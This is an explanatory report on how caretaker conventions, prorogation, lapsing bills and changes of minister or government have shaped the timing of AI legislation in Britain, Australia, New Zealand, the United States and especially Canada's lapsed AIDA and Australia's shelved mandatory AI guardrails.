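# How elections, caretaker periods and changes of government affect the timing of AI policy

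## How elections and changes of government interrupt policy

Elections and changes of government affect the timing of AI policy, meaning the laws, regulations and official instructions that governments use to control how companies and public agencies build and use artificial intelligence. An AI law can take two or three years to get from a first consultation to a final vote. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom hold national elections at least every three to five years, and the United States holds them every two, so there is a good chance that an election will take place before a slow-moving law is passed.

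Elections and changes of government interrupt policy in three ways. Ministers hold back from major decisions in the weeks around the vote. Parliament closes, and its unfinished bills lapse. New ministers, or a new president, may then drop or reverse the plans they inherit. These interruptions can happen separately. A prime minister can end a session of parliament without calling an election, and most unfinished bills then lapse. A governing party can also replace its leader between elections while parliament continues to sit.

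### Why governments hold back around a vote

In the four parliamentary countries, a government holds office only while it has the confidence of the elected chamber, meaning that a majority there supports or at least tolerates it. During an election campaign, that chamber does not exist. Governments therefore follow the caretaker convention, an unwritten rule, described in published official guidance, that they avoid major new decisions while their mandate is in doubt. The caretaker period is the time when this rule applies.

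The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* gives two reasons for the conventions. Once the House of Representatives has dissolved, nobody can hold ministers to account in the normal way, and any general election may bring another party to power. A minister who signed a ten-year contract in those weeks would bind the next government, with no parliament sitting to question the decision.

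British restrictions are also meant to keep public money and civil servants out of the ruling party's campaign, according to *Restrictions on government activity during an election campaign* by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. British officials used to call the weeks before a vote "purdah", but the usual name is now the pre-election period. The two purposes do not always require the same restrictions. Publishing routine statistics does not bind a future government, yet in 2017 departments drew complaints for applying the campaign rules too heavily to such statistics and to academics with government funding. Before the 2015 election, a House of Commons committee had asked the government to separate its caretaker rules from its purdah rules, as Foster (2015) reported.

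Petra Schleiter, an Oxford political scientist, told Foster that she blamed unclear conventions for New Zealand's 1984 exchange-rate crisis, when the outgoing prime minister refused to devalue the dollar even though the incoming government wanted to.

### What ministers put off, and who makes them

Under the Australian convention, ministers avoid significant appointments, major contracts or undertakings, and policy decisions likely to commit an incoming government. The British rule is similar. Under the Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024), ministers are expected to postpone large or contentious contracts, and any decision on which a new government might want to take a different view, unless the delay would harm the national interest or waste public money.

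Essential business goes on, including the routine work of public services, and ministers can still respond to emergencies. After no party won a majority in the British election of May 2010, the transport secretary, Andrew Adonis, dealt with the ash cloud from an Icelandic volcano. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, attended a meeting of European finance ministers and kept his Conservative and Liberal Democrat counterparts informed about the talks, as the Institute for Government's *Caretaker government* recounts.

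Whether a decision is major or ordinary is a matter of judgement. Mallesons' *2025 Federal election*, a law firm's briefing for Australian businesses, suggests considering how politically sensitive the decision is and how difficult it would be to reverse. By those standards, an agency could keep answering companies' questions about an existing voluntary AI code throughout a campaign, but a minister would wait until afterwards to decide whether to make the code compulsory. Mallesons also expects ministers to hold off on controversial delegated legislation, the rules they make under powers in an existing act.

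Work that the convention permits may still stall because the people it needs are unavailable. In *Effect of elections and caretaker period* (2025), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, warns departments that it has very little capacity during the caretaker period because it spends much of that time building drafting skills across the public service. A department that wants a bill drafted then must explain in writing why the work falls within the conventions, preferably with a senior official's signature and, if possible, evidence that both main parties support the bill. In Britain, the 2024 guidance stops cabinet committees from meeting during the election period except in exceptional circumstances, so a proposal that needs the agreement of several departments, as AI legislation usually does, has nowhere to get it.

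Enforcement relies mostly on self-discipline. In Britain, the prime minister decides whether a minister has broken the rules, while the cabinet secretary and the permanent secretaries (the top official in each department) enforce them in the civil service. The Institute for Government finds no explicit penalty for a government that ignores the principles, only the risk of a dispute with the opposition or parliament. However, a permanent secretary who objects to a spending plan, for example on grounds of propriety or value for money, can require the minister to order it in writing. If parliament is unavailable to receive the order, the department must publish it at once.

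Because the convention is not law, it gives way to legal duties. In April 2017 a British minister asked the High Court for more time to publish an air quality plan that the government was legally required to produce. The minister relied first on the guidance for that May's local elections and then on the guidance for the June general election, as Landmark Chambers' *Had we but world enough and time* explains. The judge allowed a delay until just after the local elections but refused the longer one. In Australia, too, public corporations follow the caretaker conventions only so far as their legal obligations allow. An AI regulator with a statutory deadline during a campaign would therefore still have to meet it.

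### Britain's three triggers and the one it lacks

The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), the British government's own account of the laws and conventions under which it works, says ministers should restrict their activity in three situations: before a general election, after an election with an inconclusive result, and after the government loses a vote of confidence in the House of Commons. The restrictions are fairly clear in the weeks before an election. They are less clear after an inconclusive result, when "many" of them continue to apply but the manual does not specify which. It is also vague about when they end, which may be when the monarch appoints a prime minister or when the Commons has tested the government's support. Peter Riddell, then at the Institute for Government, told Foster that officials were in practice having to make up the rules as they went along.

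Britain has no written rule limiting what a government does after its prime minister resigns between elections. The government still has its majority, parliament is still sitting, and ministers keep all their powers. How much new policy the government makes has depended on how the prime minister fell. Boris Johnson gave up the Conservative leadership in July 2022 after a wave of ministerial resignations, and the government announced no new policy until his successor took over in September. Robert Buckland, Welsh secretary in those weeks, told the Institute for Government that "we were not there to initiate new policy". Catherine Haddon points out in *Labour leadership uncertainty highlights growing ignorance about the UK's constitution* that Theresa May went on making significant policy after announcing her resignation. Haddon thinks a cabinet may sensibly limit itself during a leadership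 contest but that nothing formal requires it to.

The gap mattered again in 2026, when Keir Starmer resigned as Labour leader on 22 June and the King appointed Andy Burnham prime minister on 20 July (Institute for Government, *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?*). For those four weeks, British ministers had no written rule on whether they could launch a new policy, on AI or anything else. During the handover, Simon Case, cabinet secretary from 2020 to 2024, called for the next edition of the Cabinet Manual to cover such cases (Markson, 2026, *Cabinet Manual update 'should codify' process for mid-term prime minister switches*). Among other things, he complained that Whitehall has grown too tolerant of departing prime ministers who use their last weeks for announcements meant to secure a legacy.

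Starmer had already promised a new edition in a statement on 2 June, saying the 2011 text was badly out of date, especially on general elections (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, has since set a target of early 2027, in a letter quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026). New Zealand's manual, from its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, already has a section on mid-term transitions. British reformers have long looked to it. *Opening the door to the secret garden* (Hazell and Riddell, 2010) urged the Commons Justice Committee to support clearer public guidance and appended the New Zealand text on caretaker government.

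### When the period starts and ends

The four parliamentary countries share the idea of a caretaker government but start and stop the clock at different points.

| Country | Start | End | Most recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Dissolution of the House of Representatives | When the result is clear or, if the government changes, when the new one takes office | 2025: at most 38 days (28 March to 5 May) |
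| Canada | Dissolution, or the loss of a confidence vote | When the result clearly returns the government, or when a new one takes office | 2025: about 37 days (23 March to 29 April) |
| New Zealand | After polling day | The ceremony at which the governor-general appoints the ministers | 2023: 44 days; the 2026 period was still running on 7 December |
| United Kingdom (campaign) | A date in the official guidance, a few days before dissolution in 2024 | After polling day, if one party wins a clear majority | 2024: 41 days (25 May to 4 July) |

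Anthony Albanese called the Australian election on 28 March 2025 (York Park Group, *2025 Federal Election called*, 2025). Hawker Britton's *2025 Australian Federal Election* (2025) described the government as out of caretaker mode by the morning of 5 May, two days after the vote. Both sources are consultancies' client briefings, so the date the caretaker period ended is slightly uncertain. Australia does not officially restrict ministers' decisions before dissolution, but British civil servants often start to hold back as soon as the prime minister calls the election.

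In New Zealand, the interruption comes mainly after the election. Ministers keep full authority until election day, although governments have chosen to limit major appointments and advertising in the three months before it. Afterwards, ministers stay in office as caretakers. If the next government is already clear, they act on its advice on urgent matters. If it is not, they defer significant matters, find a short-term solution or consult the other parties. Proportional representation seldom gives one party a majority, so the length of the caretaker period depends on how quickly the parties can agree. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists caretaker periods from 11 days in 2008 to nine weeks in 1996.

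New Zealand's election of 7 November 2026 shows why nobody can plan around that length. The governing coalition had a slim majority of seats on the first count, with about 14 per cent of the votes still to come, according to The Straits Times' *What happens next after New Zealand's vote?* (2026). It lost that majority in the final count. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, was then negotiating with two old partners and a new party, Opportunity, as The News International's *NZ announces PM Luxon as acting finance minister* (2026) reported. There is no deadline for a deal, as Neville (2026) explains in *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered*, although parliament must meet within six weeks of the date set for the return of the official results. Meanwhile, five ministers who had held 22 portfolios between them lost their posts, and Luxon had to give their work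 to colleagues who may hold it for only days or weeks, as Oliver (2026) describes in *Luxon appoints Luxon as caretaker finance minister (among other appointments)*.

British handovers are usually much faster. Between 1945 and 1994, forming a government took an average of four days in Britain and 39 days in the rest of Europe, according to Schleiter's figures, quoted by Foster.

### Bills that lapse

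Caretaker restraint delays decisions, but closing a parliament also undoes work already done, because bills that have not passed lapse. Dissolution ends the whole parliament before a general election, and every member loses their seat. Prorogation ends only a session, so members keep their seats, ministers keep their full powers, and the caretaker convention does not apply. Even so, prorogation alone ends most government bills in Britain and Canada. Canadians say that such a bill "dies on the order paper", the printed list of parliamentary business.

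An election does not stop a bill that has passed both houses, provided it receives assent before parliament closes. In Britain, commissioners acting for the monarch declare royal assent to passed bills at prorogation. If parliament sits for a few days between the calling of an election and dissolution, a stage known as the wash-up, ministers can try to finish a few more bills. In 2024 the wash-up took two days. Because time is so short, the opposition can in effect choose which bills get through, so contested bills are less likely to pass. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tries to get assent for every passed bill before dissolution, because the governor-general does not give it afterwards.

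Some parliaments have procedures for reviving a lapsed bill, but the sponsoring minister has to want it back and find time for it.

Elections disrupt regulations less. A regulation already in force under an existing act stays in force when parliament dissolves, but parliament's time to object to it is paused. In Australia, either house can strike down a new regulation within a set period, which stops running at dissolution and resumes when the new parliament first sits. If a member had already given notice of a motion to strike the regulation down, the motion lapses and the full period starts again. Committee inquiries are more vulnerable, because House of Commons committees stop work at dissolution. Once parliament has set up new committees, they decide whether to resume unfinished inquiries.

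### New office-holders

A policy that survives the campaign and the closing of parliament still needs the support of the government that takes office. In Australia, a department needs policy authority, the government's approval to go ahead, before it can have a bill drafted. If the government is re-elected, its earlier approvals generally carry over, and ministers can reintroduce a lapsed bill without seeking new approval as long as they make no substantive changes. If the government changes, all the approvals expire. Officials may keep the draft and the consultation responses, but they have to persuade the new cabinet from the start.

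The new ministers also have limited knowledge of why their predecessors chose a plan. By convention, Australian ministers do not ask for records of an earlier government's deliberations. After a change of government in Britain, departments destroy the copies of cabinet papers they issued to the outgoing ministers. However, British opposition parties can hold confidential talks with senior officials before an election, which give departments early notice of any plans to create, merge or abolish departments. For the July 2024 election, these talks began in January.

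Policy can also be interrupted without an election. Ministerial turnover, the replacement of the minister responsible for a policy, can follow a reshuffle or a change of party leader. A new minister from the same party inherits the drafts and usually the manifesto, but may have different priorities. When a plan disappears at such a moment, the caretaker convention is not the cause.

### Why the United States has no caretaker period

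An American president does not depend on the confidence of Congress and serves a fixed term that ends at noon on 20 January after the election. Until then the president keeps every power of the office and can still sign executive orders (written instructions to federal agencies) and have agencies issue regulations. After the vote of 5 November 2024, Joe Biden had 76 days left in office. Congress is not dissolved for elections, and its old members go on legislating until 3 January. The country therefore always has a legislature to question the executive, so the first of the two Australian grounds for restraint does not apply.

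The other reason, that outgoing leaders should not bind incoming ones, applies in the United States as much as in Australia. Some presidents have chosen to hold back. In May 2008 George W. Bush's chief of staff told agencies to finish their regulations by 1 November except in extraordinary circumstances, but that instruction did not bind later presidents. American law deals with the problem mainly by letting incoming leaders undo late decisions.

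Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by its end expires, whoever won the election. Bills carry over between a Congress's two yearly sessions, so they expire only on 3 January of odd-numbered years. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Executive orders are the easiest to reverse, since a new president can revoke them alone on the first day. Regulations are harder because, to withdraw one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court, which can take a year or more. This gives outgoing administrations a motive to finish rules before they leave office. Federal regulations issued between a presidential election and the inauguration of a president from the other party are called midnight rules.

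The Congressional Review Act of 1996 offers a quicker way to cancel a regulation. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress, which then has a limited number of working days to pass a resolution of disapproval. The resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, whereas most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. If the president signs it, the rule loses all effect and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless a new law authorises it. Presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so the act matters most just after the White House changes party. Congress first used it in March 2001, to cancel a rule on workplace injuries that the Clinton administration had issued the previous November.

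The act's look-back provision lets a new Congress do this. If a rule arrives too close to the end of a session for Congress to have its full 60 working days, Congress gets a new period in the next session. The cut-off is 60 working days before the session ends, counted separately for each house, and the earlier of the two dates applies.

A rule that an agency sent to Congress on 1 October 2024 could still be overturned after the change of government. The session ended on 3 January 2025, and by the Congressional Research Service's count its last 60 House working days began on 16 August 2024. Congress could treat a rule received in that window as if the agency had published it on the fifteenth working day of the new session. The 60-day review period then began again and ran into the spring of 2025, when Donald Trump was in office to sign a resolution overturning the rule. A rule that reached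 Congress on 1 July 2024 was too early for this second review period.

The agency finished the October rule five weeks before the 2024 election, too early for it to be a midnight rule but still within the look-back. That period covers about eleven weeks before the election as well as the months after it. The agency could not have known the cut-off for certain at the time, because it depends on how many days each house sits afterwards. An agency that wants a contested rule to outlast a possible change of president therefore needs to aim to finish it by the early summer of an election year, much further ahead of the vote than campaign restraint begins in London or Canberra.

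## Canada: an AI bill lost when Parliament was prorogued

Canada's first attempt at a general AI law ended on 6 January 2025, sixteen weeks before a federal election. Justin Trudeau announced that day that he would resign as prime minister, and the governor general, Mary Simon, agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Every unfinished government bill lapsed, including the AI bill, C-27, which had been before the House of Commons for two and a half years.

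### What the act would have required

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced on 16 June 2022. The bill's other two parts would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law, which dates from around 2000, and set up a tribunal for data protection cases.

AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems used in business. Companies would have had to keep records on these systems, be open about them and monitor them, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The industry minister would have enforced the act with help from a commissioner inside the ministry, so the department that promotes Canadian AI companies would also have policed them. The 2022 text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell from it whether the act would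 cover their products.

The act was also narrower than its title suggests. *What's Next After AIDA?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, points out that the act rested on federal power over international and interprovincial trade, so it would not have applied to schools, hospitals or the justice system. The institute expects AI to have some of its largest social effects in those areas, which the provinces control.

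### Two and a half years in one chamber

MPs debated the bill on six days between November 2022 and April 2023, then approved it in principle on 24 April. The Liberals, New Democrats, Greens and Bloc Québécois, a Quebec nationalist party, voted in favour, and the Conservatives voted against, according to openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27*. The Commons industry committee first met on the bill five months later. It held 34 meetings on the bill in all, the last on 26 September 2024, going by the dates in the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022).

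The committee spent the first months hearing witnesses. According to the *Bill C-27 Summary Timeline* by the Canadian law firm Gowling WLG, it did not begin clause-by-clause review, in which members amend the text and vote on each clause, until April 2024. The government had already released five categories of amendments to AIDA in late 2023, including changes to the treatment of high-impact systems and to the act's fit with rules abroad. Anyone preparing evidence that winter therefore had to comment on a 2022 text that ministers no longer wanted to pass unchanged.

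*Prorogation's Digital Impact*, from another law firm, Fasken, attributes the rewriting to how the government prepared the act. According to the paper, the government consulted too little beforehand and left much of the substance to regulations. When critics objected, it tried to redesign the law while Parliament was still studying it. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, proposed 19 amendments and suggested that the government consider withdrawing the bill.

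Putting privacy reform and AIDA in one bill made this worse, because privacy reform had to wait for the argument over AI to be settled unless MPs agreed to split the bill. Fasken's lawyers saw broad agreement that Canada needed a new privacy law, but controversy over AIDA.

### Whether prorogation killed the bill

Prorogation formally ended the bill, but by then the committee had gone 102 days without meeting on it, though the Commons was sitting for most of that time. The bill still had to get through the rest of committee study, two more stages in the Commons and the whole of the Senate.

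Even without prorogation, MPs would have had only about five months to finish the bill, because the Commons normally rises for the summer in June and the law required an election by October 2025. They would have had that long only if the minority government survived, and by late December 2024 the Conservatives, the Bloc and the New Democrats had all said they would vote to bring it down.

AIDA was unlikely to become law before the election, even if Trudeau had not prorogued Parliament. The best evidence that it could have passed is the vote of April 2023, when four parties backed the bill in principle. Those parties had enough votes throughout the committee stage to pass the bill if they still wanted it, but it did not come out of committee in a year. The privacy parts of the bill had a better chance, but probably only if the government had been willing to drop AIDA.

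Prorogation ended the bill's remaining chance before the campaign began. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister, called the election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due back. The Commons did not sit between the lapse and the vote, so MPs could not restore the bill. Fasken's lawyers had already called its reinstatement a remote prospect. The caretaker convention played no part in the loss, because the caretaker period began eleven weeks after the bill lapsed.

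### A second loss for privacy and online harms

The Liberals had already lost an earlier version of the bill's privacy half. They introduced Bill C-11, their first attempt at a new private-sector privacy law, in November 2020, and it lapsed when Trudeau called an early election in August 2021. Their first online harms bill lapsed at the same time. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) covers the privacy bills across three parliaments. The C-36 in its title is the latest privacy bill, which is unrelated to the online harms bill of the same number. Canada restarts its bill numbers with each session.

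| Subject | Lapsed at dissolution, 15 August 2021 | Lapsed at prorogation, 6 January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-sector privacy | Bill C-11, introduced November 2020 | Bill C-27, Parts 1 and 2, introduced June 2022 | Bill C-36, introduced June 2026, in the Commons |
| Online harms | Bill C-36, introduced June 2021 | Bill C-63, introduced February 2024 | Bill C-34, introduced June 2026, in committee |
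| General AI rules | No bill | Bill C-27, Part 3, introduced June 2022 | No successor bill |

The government took ten months to replace the privacy bill it lost in 2021 and seventeen months to replace the one it lost in 2025. Each new bill had to start again at first reading.

Proposed rules on privacy, online harms and general AI all lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in 2025, but ministers later brought back only those on privacy and online harms. This rough comparison suggests that prorogation determined when AIDA ended, but that the next government, from the same party, decided not to replace it.

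### Rules that did not depend on the federal Parliament

Ontario passed its own AI law, Bill 194, while C-27 was stuck in committee. The bill was introduced in May 2024 and became law that November. It requires public bodies, including ministries, hospitals, schools and the police, to publish information about the AI they use, set up accountability frameworks and manage the risks. It does not regulate the private companies that were AIDA's main target.

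Other provinces moved more cautiously. By early 2025, British Columbia had published draft principles for responsible use of AI, and Quebec had adopted a statement of principles for its public bodies. In June 2026, Quebec's labour minister released a guide to AI in business that covers topics such as the use of AI to spy on workers, according to Bloc MP Gabriel Ste-Marie in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 045* (2026).

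Federal rules for the government's own use of AI also survived the prorogation. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. A department that ignores it can face an external audit or budget restrictions. The federal banking regulator also kept drafting guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. None of these measures needed a bill, but a later government can change most of them without a vote in Parliament.

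### The Carney government's approach

The Liberals won the election of 28 April 2025, again without a majority. Carney then appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In his first speech, in June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and that his regulatory work would focus on data protection and privacy, Global News reported. But he said the old bill was "not gone", according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. Later that month he told The Logic (2025) that the Liberals would not reintroduce AIDA wholesale, were considering which parts to revive and would consult before bringing in new rules.

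In the autumn Solomon again promised legislation, but added that "minority governments have their own climate" (BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*). That week the government's House leader worried that the budget might not pass, and a defeat could have led to another election within months of the last one.

The legislation came in two bills in June 2026. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would bar under-16s from holding social media accounts. It would also require AI chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Solomon linked the chatbot rules to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. He told the industry committee that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's behaviour on ChatGPT eight months before the attack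 but had not escalated the case. At least this part of the policy owed more to the shooting than to the election or what was left of AIDA.

Bill C-36, the new privacy bill, would require companies to be more open about decisions that software makes about people, such as on mortgages or jobs. Companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Gowling WLG notes that the bill contains no standalone AI act.

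On the day he tabled C-36, Solomon appeared before the committee that had studied C-27. Ste-Marie asked him whether he would introduce a bill similar to Part 3 of C-27. Solomon replied by citing the targets for jobs and business adoption in his new AI strategy. When Ste-Marie pressed him on oversight, he pointed to C-34 and the privacy bill. He did not say that a general AI bill was coming.

In Vancouver on 10 November 2026, Solomon said existing rules already covered AI in fields such as medical devices, but that what was happening at the frontier was "a real concern" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). To address it, he was relying on a further C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and on a proposed international Technology Stability Board, which would bring countries together on model testing and incident reporting. The previous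 government's voluntary code, with 46 signatories, also remains in place. Unlike AIDA, none of these measures would require developers of high-impact systems to keep records or monitor those systems.

C-34 reached committee hearings in November 2026, five months after its introduction, whereas C-27 took fifteen months. But like C-27, it can be criticised for leaving key decisions for later. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the heritage committee on 1 December that the bill defers 50 of them. Cabinet would make 19 and a commission that does not yet exist would make the other 31, according to Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*. An MP defending the bill had argued that settling everything in the text would take 1,500 pages, a claim Geist (2026) calls implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

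Leaving details to regulations may help a government pass a bill before the next election, but it also delays many of the real decisions until after that election. This is especially true of the privacy bill. Solomon does not expect its rules on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices, to take effect before 2028 (paNOW's *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026)). Geist estimates that the act as a whole will take effect around 2030, as cited in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The next federal election is due by October 2029.

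The regulator would also be closer to the government of the day. C-36 would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner, whose appointment needs the approval of both houses, to a new commission whose members cabinet appoints. JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026) reports Geist's objection that a single appointee could decide cases. If the act passes and Geist's date is right, the winner of the 2029 election will be in office when it takes effect and could rewrite cabinet's regulations without a new bill.

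## Australia: mandatory AI guardrails before and after the 2025 election

When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the May 2025 election, his Labor government had published a detailed plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI but had not chosen what kind of law to put them in, so there was no AI bill that could lapse. Labor won on 3 May and Albanese stayed in office, so a change of party cannot explain why the government had put the rules on hold by December.

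### Ten guardrails and three kinds of law

Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, launched the plan for mandatory AI guardrails in September 2024. The government had started consulting on AI about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and in January 2024 had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm. The proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), described the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

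The ten guardrails would have applied to organisations that develop high-risk AI and to those that use it to provide a product or service. These organisations would have had to publish an accountability process, manage risks, control the quality and origin of their data, test their systems before and after release, and make sure that a person could understand a system and step in. They would also have had to tell people when AI made or informed decisions about them, let those people challenge the results, share information along the supply chain and keep records for regulators. Each system would have needed a conformity assessment, a check against the guardrails, before it went on the market. The department left open whether developers, outside firms or regulators would carry out the assessments.

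The proposal would have classified an AI system as high-risk based on its possible effects on people's rights, health, safety or legal position, and on how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would have counted, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The department also proposed to cover every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Companies training the largest models, with potentially dangerous capabilities, would have had to disclose those training runs to the government.

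Ministers had three ways to make the guardrails binding.

| Option | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main drawback, in the department's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector by sector | Parliament and regulators add the guardrails to existing laws and rules, one at a time | Existing regulators | Possibly slower, with gaps and inconsistencies between sectors |
| Framework law | One act defines high-risk AI and the guardrails, which bind only when other laws refer to them | Existing regulators | Might not reach developers whom existing laws do not cover |
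| AI act | One act imposes duties across the economy | An independent AI regulator, alongside existing ones | Possible duplication, and the time and money needed to set up the regulator |

The department wanted Australia's rules to match those of other countries. The AI act would have followed Canada's AIDA in exempting sectors whose own laws already had equivalent protections. The department also adapted its definition of a general-purpose model from AIDA, and it cited Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a precedent for disclosing training runs. Ministers had not yet chosen a law when AIDA lapsed, three months after the Australian consultation closed, or when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order two weeks later.

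In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic promised four weeks of consultation, after which the government would decide on the legislation. Reporters asked him twice when he wanted the guardrails in force, and one suggested the following year, but he gave no date. In the meantime, businesses could prepare for the mandatory guardrails by following a voluntary standard published the same day.

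### Six months without a decision

The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and by 17 October the government had published 275 submissions (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported clear, risk-based regulation but wanted it to stay flexible (*Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings*, 2024). When Husic announced another round of consultation, the opposition's Fletcher and Coleman accused the government of delay and of leaving AI in the "too hard basket" (*Labor continues its go slow approach to AI*).

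When the caretaker period began on 28 March 2025, 25 weeks after the consultation closed, the government had still not announced which kind of law it would use. That left open who would enforce the guardrails and what the penalties would be. Ministers also still had to decide whether to define high-risk AI by principles or by a list of uses, and how far to ease the burden on small businesses.

In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, for five inquiries into raising productivity, one of them on data and digital technology. The terms of reference, which appear in the commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), set a deadline of mid-2025 for interim reports and gave the commission a year to finish, so its advice would arrive after the election. They cover productivity in general and do not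 mention the guardrails, which makes them poor evidence that Chalmers meant to delay the guardrails. But the pending inquiry would give a returning government that wanted to wait a reason to do so.

### A new minister and a new direction

Husic lost his ministry and his place in cabinet on 12 May, nine days after the election. The Nightly's *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies* reports that he had already met resistance to his push for an AI act, but this does not show that he lost the job over AI. Tim Ayres, a Labor senator and former union official, succeeded him. Labor's existing policy approvals generally carried over, so Ayres did not have to start again.

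In its interim report, published on 5 August 2025, the Productivity Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over a decade. It advised the government to look for gaps in existing laws, amend those laws where possible, and pass AI-specific law only as a last resort. It also advised ministers to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until they had finished looking for gaps. *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Allens, called this advice a "stop sign" for economy-wide reform.

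That month Ayres told a technology conference that the government was "going to take our time" over AI regulation. His department had reportedly started work on lighter rules that relied largely on existing law, and Labor MPs had reportedly split over the change, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). Husic, by then a backbencher, kept calling for an AI act. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told the same conference that "ministers come and go" but that abandoning all of Husic's work was dangerous.

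The government published its replacement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), on 2 December 2025. Under the plan, established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator handles AI in its own field. A new A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators. Fifteen months earlier, the same department had argued that relying on existing laws was already leaving gaps and inconsistent protection. Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that Ayres said the guardrails were on hold while the government decided their future. The Productivity Commission's final report, dated eight days after the plan, described the guardrails as the government's "previous proposal".

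Legal academics José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Henry Fraser argue in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026) that the government has not systematically fixed the problems it had identified in existing law. They point out that AI systems can act with some independence and are hard to explain, which makes it difficult to decide who is liable for harm. Australian courts had heard almost no test cases. By March 2026 the government had also scrapped its proposal for a permanent body of AI experts to advise it.

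### Why the government changed course

The caretaker period explains very little of the delay or the final decision on mandatory guardrails. It was over by early May, and no guardrails bill was before Parliament to lapse. Two days before it began, Panichi and Sinha (2025) warned in *Urgent regulatory plans stuck in Australian electoral purgatory* that rulemaking was about to shut down, and identified competition and privacy as the important unfinished files. Such a pause can push a decision from April to June, but it cannot explain why a re-elected government took until December and then decided against the guardrails. Ministers may also have avoided a contentious choice in the months before the vote, but weighing three kinds of law and at least 275 submissions could take six months even without an election.

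Husic's departure fits the timing better. He was the guardrails' main advocate, and the government's language changed within about three months of his removal. But he had failed to win agreement to an AI act as minister, and Chalmers, who had ordered the productivity inquiry, remained treasurer. By August, Chalmers was describing the government as "overwhelmingly focused on capabilities and opportunities, not just guardrails", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Australian privacy law reforms*. Husic might have lost the argument in cabinet even if he had stayed. His removal still counts as an effect of the election, because Labor chose a new ministry after winning it. He lost his place in a deal between the party's factions, which pick the ministers before the prime minister hands out the portfolios.

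There is less evidence that Australia dropped the guardrails to avoid provoking the Trump administration. Bello y Villarino and Fraser write that the start of Trump's presidency "coincided" with the abandonment of the guardrails, and they ask whether a new American government in 2028 would change Australian policy again. They cite no decision or conversation that connects the two. The Productivity Commission's advice and the change of minister fell in the same period, so timing alone does not show that American pressure was the cause. In October 2025 Australia also ruled out a copyright exception that American technology companies wanted, which would have let them train AI on Australian works without permission. A year later, with Trump still in office, it announced binding duties for frontier AI companies, many of which are American. American pressure may have mattered in 2025, but it did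 not prevent mandatory rules altogether.

Business opposition is better documented. The largest technology companies had objected to the guardrails, as Johnson reports. In May 2025, the month Ayres took the job, he and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, met Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia. According to *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (2026), an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations by the business leader and community activist Sue Barrett, the council argued that existing regulation was sufficient. DIGI, an industry group that represents Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple, made the same case in public. Barrett concedes that the meeting does not prove the council decided the outcome. Her stronger point is that she found no equivalent access for the people the guardrails were meant to protect.

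The election contributed to the 2025 change mainly through the reshuffle that followed, which brought in a minister with no stake in the earlier proposal. In August, an official report recommended a pause, so ministers could adopt much of what business wanted and cite independent advice for it. Lobbying alone does not explain the timing, because companies had been pressing their case since the consultation.

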